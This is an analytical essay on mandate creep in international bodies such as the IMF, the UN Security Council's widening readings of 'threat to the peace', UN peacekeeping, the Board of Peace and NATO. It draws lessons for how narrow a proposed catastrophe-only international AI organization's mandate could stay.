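# Mandate creep in international security institutions and its lessons for an AI body

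## What mandate creep is and what a minimal mandate would be

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends foreign currency to countries that cannot cover their payments abroad. Its founding treaty, the 1944 Articles of Agreement, contained no provision for attaching conditions to loans. During the Asian financial crisis that began in 1997, the Fund's lending program for Indonesia included 140 structural conditions, which demanded reforms of laws and institutions, such as privatization, on top of the usual targets for the budget and the money supply. *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective* (Babb and Buira, 2004) traces how the Fund came to impose such conditions. Sarah Babb is a sociologist, and Ariel Buira worked for the secretariat of the G24, a group of developing countries, so the paper partly reflects the borrowers' perspective.

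A mandate is the set of purposes and powers that states have given an international body, in its treaty or in later decisions. Mandate creep is a widening of what the body does beyond the purposes its founders agreed, usually step by step and without an amendment to the treaty. Critics of the IMF and the World Bank usually call it "mission creep". Many who use the term mean it as a criticism, but a wider mandate can also be a better one. Scholars have begun to propose an international body for artificial intelligence (AI) whose only task would be to prevent catastrophe, and governments that might join need some idea of whether its mandate would stay that narrow.

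### Four changes that look alike

An organization's growth is a poor guide to whether its mandate has expanded. If states build more nuclear reactors and an inspectorate hires more inspectors to visit them, its staff and budget rise but its purposes don't change. Conversely, a lender can add a new subject to its loan agreements without hiring anyone.

Amendment changes a mandate openly, because governments rewrite the treaty by the treaty's own procedure and their consent is on record. But an amendment can also come late, when it approves a practice the institution has already established. The IMF developed conditional lending during the 1950s, and members wrote it into the Articles only in 1969, through what Babb and Buira call "an unassuming amendment".

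Reinterpretation widens a mandate without changing its text. The 1944 Articles listed high employment and real income among the Fund's purposes. From the 1980s, the Fund's leadership cited that purpose to argue that the Fund's job included economic growth, and used this argument to justify conditions on trade and privatization. Joseph Gold, for many years the director of the Fund's legal department, thought this was indefensible in logic and in law because it turned a purpose into "jurisdiction over economic growth". A purpose explains what a body's existing powers are for, but in Gold's view it does not grant new ones.

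Members may also give a body a new task by decision or by pressure. According to *From Reluctant Champion to Development Ringmaster*, rich countries and campaigning organizations pressed the World Bank to extend its mission beyond macroeconomic reform. Babb and Buira use the term "mission push" for pressure from one powerful member, and they attribute the IMF's structural conditions mainly to the United States Treasury. Scholars disagree about how often members initiate new tasks. The Geneva Graduate Institute's research project *How International Bureaucrats Shape Bioethics* tests the rival hypothesis that enterprising officials are mainly responsible.

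Whether a task assigned by the members counts as mandate creep depends on whether it is compared with the institution's current mandate or its founding purposes. Later decisions are part of a mandate, so a task may fall within the current mandate and still depart greatly from the founding purposes. The founding purposes are the better standard here because they are all that a state can read when deciding whether to join a new body.

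### Implied powers

A mandate can widen without an amendment or a new task, because international law allows a body implied powers, which its treaty does not mention but which are necessary for the purposes the treaty states. The standard authority is the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). After people in UN service had suffered a series of attacks and accidents, the General Assembly asked the Court in December 1948 whether the UN could bring an international claim against a government responsible for such an injury. It asked about both the damage to the UN itself and the damage to the victim.

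The Charter did not settle even the preliminary question of whether the UN was a legal person that could hold rights against states. The Court inferred the answer from the UN's work. States had given the organization organs and special tasks and had promised to assist it, and it could not do those tasks if fifty-eight or more foreign ministries had to act together every time. The Court concluded that members must therefore have given it the capacity to bring claims. All fifteen judges agreed that the UN could claim for damage to itself.

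Whether the UN could claim for the victim's own losses was a harder question, because by custom only a state brings such a claim, and only for its own nationals. The Court laid down a general rule that the UN has those powers which, "though not expressly provided in the Charter", belong to it by necessary implication because they are essential to its duties. It then tried to show that the power to claim for victims was necessary. The UN sends agents into disturbed places, and an agent's home state may have no legal ground for a claim, or no wish to make one. An agent who had to rely on his own government for protection might also lose the independence that the Charter requires of him. The judges accepted this by eleven votes to four.

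One of the four, the American judge Green Hackworth, agreed that implied powers exist and relied on them himself for the UN's claim on its own behalf. But in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth* (1949), he called the UN an organization of "delegated and enumerated powers" and insisted that "powers not expressed cannot freely be implied." He saw no necessity for the second claim, because agents kept their nationality and their governments could still act for them. He also pointed out that the treaties of the International Labour Organization, the World Health Organization, the IMF and others contained much the same clause on staff independence, so the Court's argument would give them all the power to bring such claims. If states wanted the UN to have that power, he added, they could grant it by agreement, and nobody could then question it.

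Both camps applied the same test and got opposite results. How much the word "necessary" restrains a body depends on how strictly it is applied, and in daily practice the body or its members usually apply it, rather than a court. The International Court of Justice also used a looser phrase in the opinion, saying that the UN's rights and duties depend on its purposes and functions as specified or implied in its constituent documents "and developed in ...". On a generous reading, practice creates functions, which then imply powers. The Court did not go that far in 1949, since the UN gained only a means of protecting work it already had and not a new purpose.

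The ruling nonetheless reduced the role of consent, because a state that had never signed the Charter could now face a claim from the UN. *Jural Personality of the United Nations*, an editorial comment on the case, observed that the Court went beyond the Charter's articles in allowing claims against any government. The judges reasoned that fifty states, the vast majority at the time, could create a legal person that other states had to recognize.

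### Why creep matters, and the case for adaptation

Under mandate creep, an international body's powers grow beyond the treaty that parliaments ratified. Such bodies are founded on treaties, which get whatever democratic authority they have from the governments that sign them. In *A Political Constitution for the Pluralist World Society?*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2005) argued that once such a body begins to exercise something like government, it soon needs more legitimacy than the treaty can supply. Voters who dislike the result have no election in which to reject it.

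A second harm of mandate creep is that an institution starts to decide questions its founders deliberately left alone. John Maynard Keynes and Harry Dexter White, whose ideas shaped the IMF, wanted governments to have room for their own economic policies, and the 1944 Articles recognized a government's right to control flows of capital across its borders. By the 1990s, according to Babb and Buira, the Fund's conditions included removing such controls, and in 1997 its Interim Committee endorsed their removal as a goal. Jacques Polak, one of the Fund's best-known economists, objected that Article I did not list promoting capital flows among the Fund's purposes. Governments differ on how open an economy should be to foreign money, and many of them had joined the Fund when its Articles left that choice to them.

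Easterly's criticism of mandate creep in *The World Bank and Low-Income Countries* is managerial. He argues that the Bank can be accountable only if it has a definite set of tasks, with some reward for results and some penalty for failure, and says it has "a really bad case of mission creep." This criticism applies even where every member approved the new tasks, because an agency with many objectives can nearly always point to one that went well.

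Defenders of adaptation answer that a treaty is a tool whose drafters cannot foresee what the job will require. According to *From Reluctant Champion to Development Ringmaster*, the World Bank broadened its mission because it learned from experience that development takes many more inputs than economic reform. Habermas offers this side some support in another essay, where he compares the charters of the UN, the World Trade Organization and the European Union to a suit a couple of sizes too big, waiting for a stronger body of law to fill it. Hackworth's reply that states can always agree to add a power understates how hard that can be. Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment takes effect only when two thirds of the members ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any one of those five can block a change.

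The adaptation argument is strongest where the old purpose is definite and only the means are missing, as in the 1949 case. It is much weaker for a purpose like "development", because almost any good thing contributes to development and an institution can always cite experience as a reason to do more. Learning is then hard to tell apart from creep, and who gets to decide matters more than what the text means.

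### A world organization with two tasks

One response to mandate creep is to give a body so few tasks that its limits are clear. Habermas's proposal for the United Nations is the best-known philosophical version. He took the problem from Immanuel Kant, who in the eighteenth century saw two ways to achieve lasting peace: a world republic, which he feared might become despotic, and a looser league of states as a substitute. Habermas wanted neither, and *Does the Constitutionalization of International Law Still Have a Chance?* (Habermas, 2006) instead outlines a three-level world order, the same design as in the 2005 essay.

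A reformed UN would be at the top, with two functions, securing peace and protecting human rights. It could authorize sanctions and force, if necessary to protect people from their own government, but the states would keep the troops. He wanted the reform to separate this core from the UN's surrounding special organizations. Nation-states make up the lowest level. At the level between, which he calls transnational, governments would go on coordinating technical matters such as telecommunications standards and the containment of epidemics. Also at this level, the great powers and regional unions modeled on the European Union would bargain over energy, environmental, financial and economic policy in "permanent conferences and negotiating forums". He conceded that the United States was the only player yet able to do this.

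Habermas draws the line according to what people can accept without a common parliament. Duties to refrain from wars of aggression and crimes against humanity are, he claims, rooted in all cultures. If a Security Council enforced them evenly, under the control of an international criminal court, its work would be closer to judging than to politics. Economic rules are different because they determine who gets what. Inside a state, democratic procedures justify such decisions, however poorly, but the world has no equivalent, and shared moral conviction is "an overly slender basis" for economic rules.

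Habermas also thought the organization would stay small because the UN, unlike a state, "lacks the competence to define or expand its own competences at will," as he puts it in a longer typescript of *A political constitution for the pluralist world society?*. This is correct as law, since only states can amend the Charter. It is less reliable as a prediction, because the UN's own court found an unwritten power in the Charter in 1949. His minimal mandate is also broader than it first appears. He notes that the Security Council's authority has come to cover human rights as well as international security, and that the UN's human rights covenants now extend to the material conditions of life, and so begin to reach into economic policy.

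### A catastrophe-only mandate for AI

Some proposals apply the same idea to a single technology. Under a catastrophe-only AI mandate, an international body would work to prevent mass-scale harm from advanced AI and leave all other AI policy to states. Judit Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* calls for the European Union to launch such an organization, which would deal only with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Bayer considers privacy, bias and market regulation important, but she leaves them out because she sees no prospect of global agreement on them. She expects a narrow aim to attract governments with very different political and ethical outlooks. This is close to Habermas's reasoning about peace, in which almost everyone wants to avoid the worst outcome, so a body that deals only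 with that outcome need not settle what a good one looks like. Yet Bayer also suggests that the organization could in time develop branches for ethics, human rights or data governance, which would give governments that signed because those subjects were missing reason for concern.

### Five questions for every case

The UN Security Council, NATO, the IMF, the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, differ greatly in size and legal form, but asking the same five questions about each makes their histories comparable.

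1. What did the text say? The text is the founding treaty or, for a body without one, the decision that set it up. Some purposes were broad from the first day, and a body that later makes full use of one has not crept anywhere.
2. Which phrase did the body or its members stretch? Usually there is an open-ended criterion, a legal phrase whose reach depends on judgment. "Threat to the peace" in the UN Charter is the famous one, and the IMF's purpose of high employment and real income served in the same way.
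3. Who pushed? It may have been staff, a dominant member, a majority of members or campaigners outside, and the answer affects the remedy. Rules that bind a secretariat, meaning the permanent staff, do little against a powerful government.
4. What check applied? Candidates include a veto, a vote on the budget, a court, an expiry date and the plain refusal of a state to cooperate. A check that existed on paper and that nobody used counts for less than one that stopped something.
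5. Did anyone ever reverse the widening? The answer may be a matter of degree. The average IMF program contained 2 formal structural conditions in 1987 and 16 in 1997, and by 1999 the figure had come down to 12, a real retreat that still left it at six times the starting point.

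## The Security Council and the widening of "threat to the peace"

The United Nations Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", although the strongest powers of any international body depend on that phrase. The UN Security Council, which holds those powers, has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In Article 24, the UN's members give the Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Article 39 leaves the Council to determine whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists.

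After such a finding, the Council may order measures short of force under Article 41, such as a trade embargo, or authorize force under Article 42, and Article 25 obliges every member state to carry out its decisions. Without one, it can do little more than investigate and recommend. The Charter's main protection for a state's internal affairs is Article 2(7), which keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state but makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that opens with Article 39. The Council can therefore act on a civil war or a persecution that it classes as a threat to the peace. The delegates who drafted the Charter in San Francisco in 1945 considered listing the acts that would count as aggression, but decided against it because they wanted the Council to be free to judge each case.

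The Charter's drafters relied on voting rules to restrain the Council. Under Article 27, non-procedural decisions need nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each of the five a veto. Read literally, this means an abstention by a permanent member would also block a decision. But the Council's members have not counted abstentions as vetoes since its earliest years, and the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. This reinterpretation made later ones easier, because a permanent member that dislikes a wide reading of the Charter can let it pass without endorsing it, as China has done repeatedly.

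### Rhodesia and South Africa

During the Cold War the Council seldom found a threat to the peace or a breach of it, because either superpower could veto such a finding. It found a breach of the peace in Korea in June 1950, when the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council had imposed mandatory sanctions on only two states, and both cases concerned white minority rule in southern Africa.

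Rhodesia was a British colony whose white minority declared independence in November 1965 to avoid handing power to the black majority. In Resolution 232 of December 1966, the Council determined that the situation was a threat to international peace and security, although Rhodesia had not attacked anyone. It banned trade in Rhodesia's main exports and the supply of oil and arms to it. Eleven members voted for the resolution, and Bulgaria, France, Mali and the Soviet Union abstained. Dean Acheson, a former US Secretary of State, argued that the matter was domestic and that the UN had no business in it. The Council could answer that Britain was still the lawful sovereign and had asked for the sanctions, a legal argument it would lack in later cases.

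The Council was more cautious about South Africa. In November 1977 it unanimously adopted Resolution 418, which identified South Africa's acquisition of arms as the threat and imposed only an arms embargo. The preamble condemned apartheid, but the Council did not find that apartheid was in itself a threat to the peace. For more than a decade afterwards, the phrase still referred mainly to the danger of fighting between states.

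### From refugees to epidemics

In early 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Iraqi army crushed uprisings by Kurds in the north and Shiites in the south. Huge numbers of people fled toward Turkey and Iran. In Resolution 688 of 5 April 1991, the Council condemned the repression, found that its consequences threatened peace and security in the region, and insisted that Iraq admit relief organizations. The threat originated in a government's treatment of its own citizens, which was new, although the Council tied it to the refugees crossing borders. The resolution also recalled Article 2(7), did not invoke Chapter VII and authorized no force. Even so, only ten members voted in favor, while Cuba, Yemen and Zimbabwe voted against and China and India abstained. The United States, Britain and France later cited the resolution in support of the no-fly zones they enforced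 over Iraq, which went beyond what the Council had agreed to.

On 31 January 1992 the Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government. Its president read out a statement, which needed every member's assent but no vote, declaring that "non-military sources of instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had become threats to peace and security. Taken alone, this wording covers nearly everything governments do. The next sentence is narrower, because it assigns these problems to the UN membership as a whole, working through "the appropriate bodies", of which the Council is only one. The statement created no powers, but it mattered because fifteen governments, including China's, had agreed that non-military problems could threaten peace.

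Within a year the Council applied the idea to Somalia, where the state had collapsed and armed factions were blocking food deliveries during a famine. In Resolution 794 of 3 December 1992, it found that the "magnitude of the human tragedy" was itself a threat to international peace and security, and it authorized "all necessary means", its usual phrase for force, to secure the delivery of relief. In the case of Iraq it had relied on refugees and the danger to neighboring countries, but it relied on neither here. The vote was unanimous, partly because the drafters called the situation unique and the response exceptional, and partly because Somalia had no government to object. Calling a situation unique reassures states that fear a precedent, but it did not stop the Council from authorizing force for humanitarian ends in several other countries during the 1990s.

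Resolution 827 of 25 May 1993 widened the means the Council used to respond to a threat to the peace. The Council had already found such a threat in the former Yugoslavia, and it now created an international criminal tribunal to try individuals for war crimes committed there. Article 41 mentions economic and diplomatic sanctions but no courts. States would normally have set up such a court by treaty, but a treaty would have taken years, and governments whose officials might face trial could have refused to join. Brazil and China voiced reservations about creating the court by resolution, but they voted in favor, and the resolution passed unanimously.

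Until 2001, even the Council's broadest finding of a threat to the peace concerned a particular place. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373. It declared that any act of international terrorism is a threat to international peace and security, and ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. Several of these duties came from a 1999 treaty on the financing of terrorism that few states had ratified and that was not yet in force. The Council's fifteen members had made parts of that treaty binding on every UN member state. The resolution did not define terrorism and had no end date.

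The Council repeated the method in Resolution 1540 of 28 April 2004, which requires all states to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Pakistan, then an elected member, objected that the Council could not legislate for the world, but voted for the text after the drafters softened it. The resolution also passed unanimously. The committee that oversees it was given a term of no more than two years, but the Council has repeatedly extended that term, most recently to November 2032, although it has let time limits stand in other cases. For a skeptical government, the lesson is that an expiry date restrains a body only if someone is willing to let it expire.

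In March 2011 the Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi was sending troops toward the rebel city of Benghazi, and the Arab League asked the Council for a no-fly zone. Resolution 1973 of 17 March authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation force. The Council had sent troops to protect civilians before, but usually with the host government's agreement or where no working government existed. It had not previously authorized force against a functioning state to protect civilians. Ten members voted in favor, while Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. NATO came to lead the bombing that followed, which continued until Qaddafi had fallen. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on Syria, and the Russian ambassador cited Libya as a reason. Governments that had allowed a broad reading of the Council's mandate over Libya became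 much less willing to allow another.

The Council widened the term furthest three years later, in response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In Resolution 2177 of 18 September 2014, it found that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak constituted a threat to international peace and security. In 2000 it had warned only that HIV/AIDS, if unchecked, might pose a risk to stability. The Ebola resolution passed unanimously with about 130 co-sponsors. It is the least coercive of the series, since the Council did not invoke Chapter VII and mostly called on states to send help and lift travel bans.

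The Council was more guarded about COVID-19. Resolution 2532, adopted in July 2020 after months of dispute between the United States and China, described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" peace and security. That wording comes from the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement of disputes, under which the Council cannot impose sanctions.

Five of the seven resolutions passed without an opposing vote or an abstention, so a few states did not impose this change on the rest. The series also does not show that the Council can act against anything it dislikes. The Council authorized force in Somalia and Libya, where people were already dying in armed conflict, and it gave no orders in the Ebola resolution, which was the furthest removed from armed conflict. The two resolutions on counterterrorism and weapons are the exception, since they impose binding duties on a general subject. They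 are also the hardest to reconcile with the founders' purposes, because states outside the Council could not refuse them as they could have refused a treaty.

### Longer mandates for peacekeepers

The Charter has no article on peacekeeping. The General Assembly sent the first armed peacekeeping force to Egypt during the Suez crisis of 1956, with the host government's consent, and such missions became routine. Their mandates have since grown. The Council set out the main tasks of its 1964 Cyprus force in a single paragraph: to prevent renewed fighting and to help restore law and order. The mandate of the mission in the Central African Republic, which began in 2014, fills fourteen pages, and its tasks range from protecting civilians to coordinating help with elections and supporting local reconciliation. UN diplomats call these texts "Christmas tree" mandates, because every party to the negotiation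 adds something.

*Decorating the “Christmas Tree”* (Oksamytna and Lundgren, 2021) examines whether the Security Council or the UN Secretariat added tasks to the mandates of nineteen missions that the Council launched between 1998 and 2014. Before a mission begins, the Secretariat sends the Council a report with recommended tasks, and member states then draft the resolution. The paper compares the tasks in the two documents. The Secretariat recommended 238 tasks, of which the Council accepted 212 (89 percent) and rejected 26. The Council also added 24 tasks of its own, and it changed the list for seventeen of the nineteen missions.

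The mandates grew longer and their content changed. Recommended lists typically had five to ten tasks at first, and twelve to twenty after the Liberia mission of 2003. Peacebuilding tasks try to change the conditions that lead to war, for example by reforming the courts or the police. They rose from 41 percent of tasks in the 1990s to 52 percent in the 2010s, while conventional peacekeeping tasks fell from 50 to 38 percent.

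The Council was twice as likely to drop a peacebuilding task (12 percent) as a peacekeeping one (6 percent), probably because peacebuilding is slow and expensive. It accepted about 92 percent of tasks that had appeared in earlier mandates and about 77 percent of new ones, but these figures are approximate because the published counts behind them do not add up. Yet 29 percent of the tasks the Council added were new, and several of its additions, such as the protection of civilians, could require troops to fight. Oksamytna and Lundgren conclude that the Council does not oppose expansion as long as it controls the direction, and that it is mainly responsible for the shape of modern peacekeeping. The United States, which then paid nearly 28 percent of the cost, dropped tasks more often than France did.

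As the researchers acknowledge, the high rate of agreement does not by itself show that officials persuaded the Council, because officials who correctly guessed what it would accept would produce the same figure. The researchers also examined only each mission's first mandate, because later reports were too vague to code, so the data leave out anything the Council added after troops arrived. The study is good evidence that UN staff did not drive the growth alone, but it can't show how much of that growth they started.

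Nadin (2014), in *An Argument for More Focused UN Peacekeeping Mandates*, argues that long lists of tasks distract a mission from security and from the political process it is meant to support. He counts 41 tasks in the mandate for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He contrasts this with the mission in Eastern Slavonia, a region of Croatia that the UN governed from 1996 to 1998. Its head, Jacques Paul Klein, said the mandate was thirteen sentences long and came down to six measurable objectives. That mission did well, but it also had a small territory and a peace agreement, and the short mandate may have been a result of those advantages as much as a cause of success.

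A short mandate can still leave a great deal of power to the people who carry it out. In 1999 the Council put UN administrators in charge of governing Kosovo and East Timor, and Ford and Oppenheim (2008), in *Neotrusteeship or Mistrusteeship?*, describe the result as "authority creep". The mandates were vague about how far the administrators had to share decisions with local politicians. Sharing decisions caused delays, and the administrators had little time, so they tended to use their discretion to keep decisions for themselves. Their control over the territories grew even though their tasks stayed the same. Ford and Oppenheim predicted that this would make China and Russia, which defend a strict view of sovereignty, less willing to approve such administrations.

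### Courts and vetoes

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb and the first person to stand trial before the Yugoslavia tribunal, brought the first serious judicial challenge to an Article 39 finding. He argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal. The trial judges held that they could not review the Council's decision. In October 1995 the Appeals Chamber held that the tribunal could review it, at least as far as necessary to establish its own jurisdiction. It said that neither the text nor the spirit of the Charter makes the Council "unbound by law", and that even a finding of a threat to the peace must stay within the UN's purposes and principles.

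Tadić lost nonetheless. The judges reasoned that the list in Article 41 only gives examples, so the measures could include a court. To find a threat to the peace, they relied on practice: the Council had often treated civil wars as such threats, and UN members in general accepted this. The ruling thus set a legal limit on the Council but allowed the Council's own practice to help define that limit. The International Court of Justice had provided a basis for such reasoning in 1949, when it referred to functions "developed in practice".

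A court outside the UN put a firmer check on sanctions against named individuals. In October 2001 the Council's sanctions committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets as the Council required. Nobody had shown him the evidence or heard his side, and he could not appeal to any judge at the UN. He sued in the EU's courts, where a lower court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out a Council resolution. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice reversed this ruling and annulled the EU's regulation as it applied to Kadi, because it violated his rights to a defense, to judicial review and to property. The court did not rule on the resolution itself, but held that the EU could not enforce it by unlawful means.

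The Council had already made one concession in 2006, when it created an office to receive requests for removal from the list, but the office only passed them on. In December 2009, after the Kadi judgment, it set up an independent ombudsperson to examine the requests. From 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name took effect after sixty days, unless the committee unanimously decided otherwise or a member took the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the list this way in October 2012. The European court ruled for him again in July 2013 because the authorities had produced no evidence to support the allegations against him.

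Kadi's case is the clearest example of an outside body forcing the Council to change how it works. The challenge succeeded because the Council depends on banks and governments to apply its sanctions. But the ombudsperson handles only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list, and the Council kept its power to sanction individuals.

In the case of climate change, a veto stopped the Council from widening its definition of a "threat to the peace". Britain first brought the subject to the Council in 2007. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a draft resolution that would have made climate-related security risks a regular part of the Council's conflict-prevention work and asked the Secretary-General for a report. It would have imposed no duties on any state's emissions. Twelve members voted for it and 113 states co-sponsored it, but Russia vetoed it, India also voted against, and China abstained.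 India and Russia argued that climate policy belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where every state has a seat. They worried about what a general statement would lead to, and Resolution 1373 had given them reason to.

The veto blocked a general rule on climate change, but the Council had already recognized the effects of climate change on stability around Lake Chad in 2017, and it has mentioned them in mandates for particular missions. The Council has ended many of its measures, including the sanctions on Rhodesia in 1979 and on South Africa in 1994, but it has never disowned one of its wider readings of "threat to the peace", and no court has struck down an Article 39 finding. The closest the Council has come to retreating is the milder wording it chose for COVID-19.

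### The Board of Peace

A recent case shows a new way for a mandate to widen, in which the Council gives a body a narrow task and the body's founders then write it a broad constitution. In *Resolution 2803* of 17 November 2025, the Council endorsed President Donald Trump's plan to end the war in Gaza and welcomed a new "Board of Peace" as a transitional administration there. The Board was to set the framework for rebuilding Gaza and coordinate its funding until the Palestinian Authority had completed its reforms and could take back control. The Council authorized the Board to supervise a committee of Palestinian technocrats that would run daily services. It also authorized states working with the Board to form an International Stabilization Force, which may use "all necessary measures" to demilitarize the territory and protect civilians.

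The legal basis is thinner than in the earlier resolutions. The Council determined that the situation "threatens the regional peace and the security of neighboring states", which is close to the wording of Article 39 but not identical. It did not cite Chapter VII. The Board and the force may take on any necessary "additional tasks", but only to carry out the Gaza plan. The authorization ends on 31 December 2027 unless the Council acts again, and the Board must report to the Council every six months.

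The vote was thirteen to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The United Nations' meeting record, *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025), shows that vagueness was the main complaint. China's representative said the text was unclear on the structure, composition and terms of reference of both bodies. Slovenia's representative, who voted in favor, asked for clear terms of reference for the Board. Russia's representative warned that the document must not become a "fig leaf" for American and Israeli experiments in the occupied territory.

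The terms of reference came two months later, and the Council did not write them. Magid (2026), in *Full text*, published the charter that Washington had attached to its invitations to world leaders. The word "Gaza" does not occur in it. Article 1 describes an international organization that promotes stability and lawful government and secures peace "in areas affected or threatened by conflict", anywhere in the world. The two texts differ on nearly every point that bears on mandate creep:

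| | Resolution 2803 | The Board's charter |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Gaza | Any area affected or threatened by conflict |
| Task | Carry out the plan for Gaza | Promote stability, restore lawful government, secure peace |
| Duration | To 31 December 2027, unless the Council acts again | Lapses at the end of each odd-numbered year, unless the Chairman renews it |
| Oversight | Report to the Council every six months | Majority vote of members, subject to the Chairman's approval |
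| Interpretation | Not specified | The Chairman has the final say |

The Board of Peace's charter names Trump personally as Chairman, rather than giving the post to the US president. Just Security's *Establishing the Board of Peace* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that he would therefore keep the post after his presidency, until he resigned or an executive board he had chosen unanimously declared him incapable. He also decides which states to invite. Members serve for three years unless they pay more than $1 billion in the first year. Changes to the chapters on membership, governance and money need every member's consent, but two thirds of the members can rewrite the mission with the Chairman's agreement, which suggests that the founders did not want a fixed purpose.

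Opinio Juris' *The Charter of the Board of Peace* (2026), a blog article, reads the charter as a design for a wholesale alternative to the UN and doubts that the Board has the international legal personality it claims. In practice, the charter gives the Board less power than its wording suggests. Under Article 2.2, the Board has no jurisdiction inside a member state and can't oblige a member to join a mission, and all its funding is voluntary. As Just Security notes, the Board could not send a force like the one for Gaza to another country without a similar Security Council decision or the host state's consent. The Council's finding of a threat to the peace covers Gaza, and the Board's members can't extend it by treaty.

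At the signing ceremony in Davos on 22 January 2026, American officials still talked mostly about Gaza, and the White House's *President Trump Ratifies Board of Peace in Historic Ceremony* (2026) presents the Board as a means to rebuild the territory. Trump had said that the Board's remit would extend to other conflicts, according to *What is US President Donald Trump's 'Board of Peace'?*, a Reuters explainer published by Dunya News. The explainer lists more than two dozen founding members, including Israel, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Turkey. Britain, France, Germany, Norway, Sweden, Brazil and Mexico declined, and China and Russia have not joined. In the Washington Institute's *The Board of Peace* (June 2026), the Middle East analyst Ghaith al-Omari judged that the Board had minimal chances of taking on a global role unless it first made progress in Gaza.

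Progress there has been slow. Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza before the war, accepted the Board's disarmament plan on 30 July, but the plan stalled because Israel doubted that Hamas would hand over all its weapons (The Times of Israel, *Board of Peace delivers bleak update to Security Council*). In its second report to the Council, in mid-November, the Board complained that Israel had still not let the Palestinian administrators begin work, and it asked the Council to press both sides (ETV Bharat, *Board Of Peace Delivers Bleak Report On Gaza*, 2026). On 29 November Israel's caretaker government approved a first "pilot" deployment of the stabilization force. Its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said the next day that the soldiers would come from Morocco and Uganda (Vanguard, *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan*, 2026).

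So far the wider mandate exists mainly on paper, because governments have refused to join, donors have not paid enough and an occupying power has withheld its permission. None of these restraints depends on the Board's charter, and all of them could change. The charter and the Council's authorization for Gaza both come up for renewal at the end of 2027. The Chairman can extend the charter alone if he does so by 21 November of that year. The Council can extend its authorization only if China and Russia again choose not to veto it. If either does, the Board could outlive its UN mandate and keep only the global mandate it gave itself in its charter.

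## NATO beyond territorial defence

Unlike the Security Council, which can act on a threat anywhere in the world, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) began with a promise to defend one region. The United States, Canada and ten European states founded this military alliance through *The North Atlantic Treaty* (1949). Article 5 commits members to treat an armed attack on any of them "in Europe or North America" as an attack on all. Each must then help the victim with "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include force. Article 6 limits this commitment to attacks on the members' territory in Europe and North America, their islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer, and their forces, ships and aircraft in that area or the Mediterranean. Article 5 therefore did not cover Argentina's 1982 invasion of the British-ruled Falkland Islands.

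NATO's members made changes in writing to the area covered by the treaty's defence guarantee. They revised Article 6 in 1951 to bring in Turkey, and in January 1963 they recorded that its references to French Algeria no longer applied.

Other parts of the treaty are broader. In the preamble, the members resolve to unite for "the preservation of peace and security" as well as for collective defense, and to promote stability in the North Atlantic area. Article 4 lets any member call for consultations when it thinks its security is under threat, wherever the threat comes from. The treaty's articles neither provide for nor forbid military operations beyond the members' own defense, although Articles 1 and 7 keep the members bound by the UN Charter's rules on force.

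The treaty does not name an enemy, but its members signed it because of the Soviet Union. In November 1991, four months after the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact dissolved and a month before the Soviet Union did, NATO's leaders adopted *The Alliance's New Strategic Concept*. A Strategic Concept sets out what the alliance is for and how its forces should prepare, and no parliament ratifies it. The leaders declared the old "monolithic, massive" threat gone and listed a wide range of risks in its place, from ethnic rivalries in eastern Europe to terrorism and interruptions in the flow of vital resources. They did not yet claim new powers to deal with these risks. They confirmed that the alliance's scope and its members' duties "remain unchanged", and promised that none of the alliance's weapons would "ever be used except in self-defence".

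### "Out of area or out of business"

Many people doubted that an alliance with no enemy could last if it only defended its members' territory. In August 1993 Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana, gave a speech at the US State Department titled *NATO: Out of Area or Out of Business* (1993). That autumn three American analysts, Asmus, Kugler and Larrabee (1993), developed the argument in *Building a New NATO*, published in Foreign Affairs. They reasoned that NATO would become irrelevant and lose American support if it ignored Europe's main security problems. Those were now the Balkan wars and the weakness of the new democracies to the east, all outside members' territory. They thought no other body could take on these problems. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which included nearly every European state, had 53 members and could not speak with one voice, while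 NATO had a command structure and working logistics.

The slogan makes survival the test of a mandate, and a critic can fairly ask why an alliance that has done its job should not close. Its supporters answered that NATO's collapse would itself make Europe more dangerous. Manfred Wörner, the Secretary General, warned in his September *Speech by the Secretary General of NATO* (1993) that without the alliance European states might go back to rival national armies and secret pacts. He also thought the slogan out of date, because NATO was already enforcing a UN arms embargo and a no-fly zone in the former Yugoslavia. He claimed to belong neither to the "minimalists", who wanted NATO to keep to collective defense, nor to the "maximalists", who wanted it to admit new members at once and intervene assertively. A month later, in *A New NATO for a New Era* (1993), he told an audience in Washington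 that "each and every major security task of our time" required NATO, which is hard to tell apart from the maximalist view.

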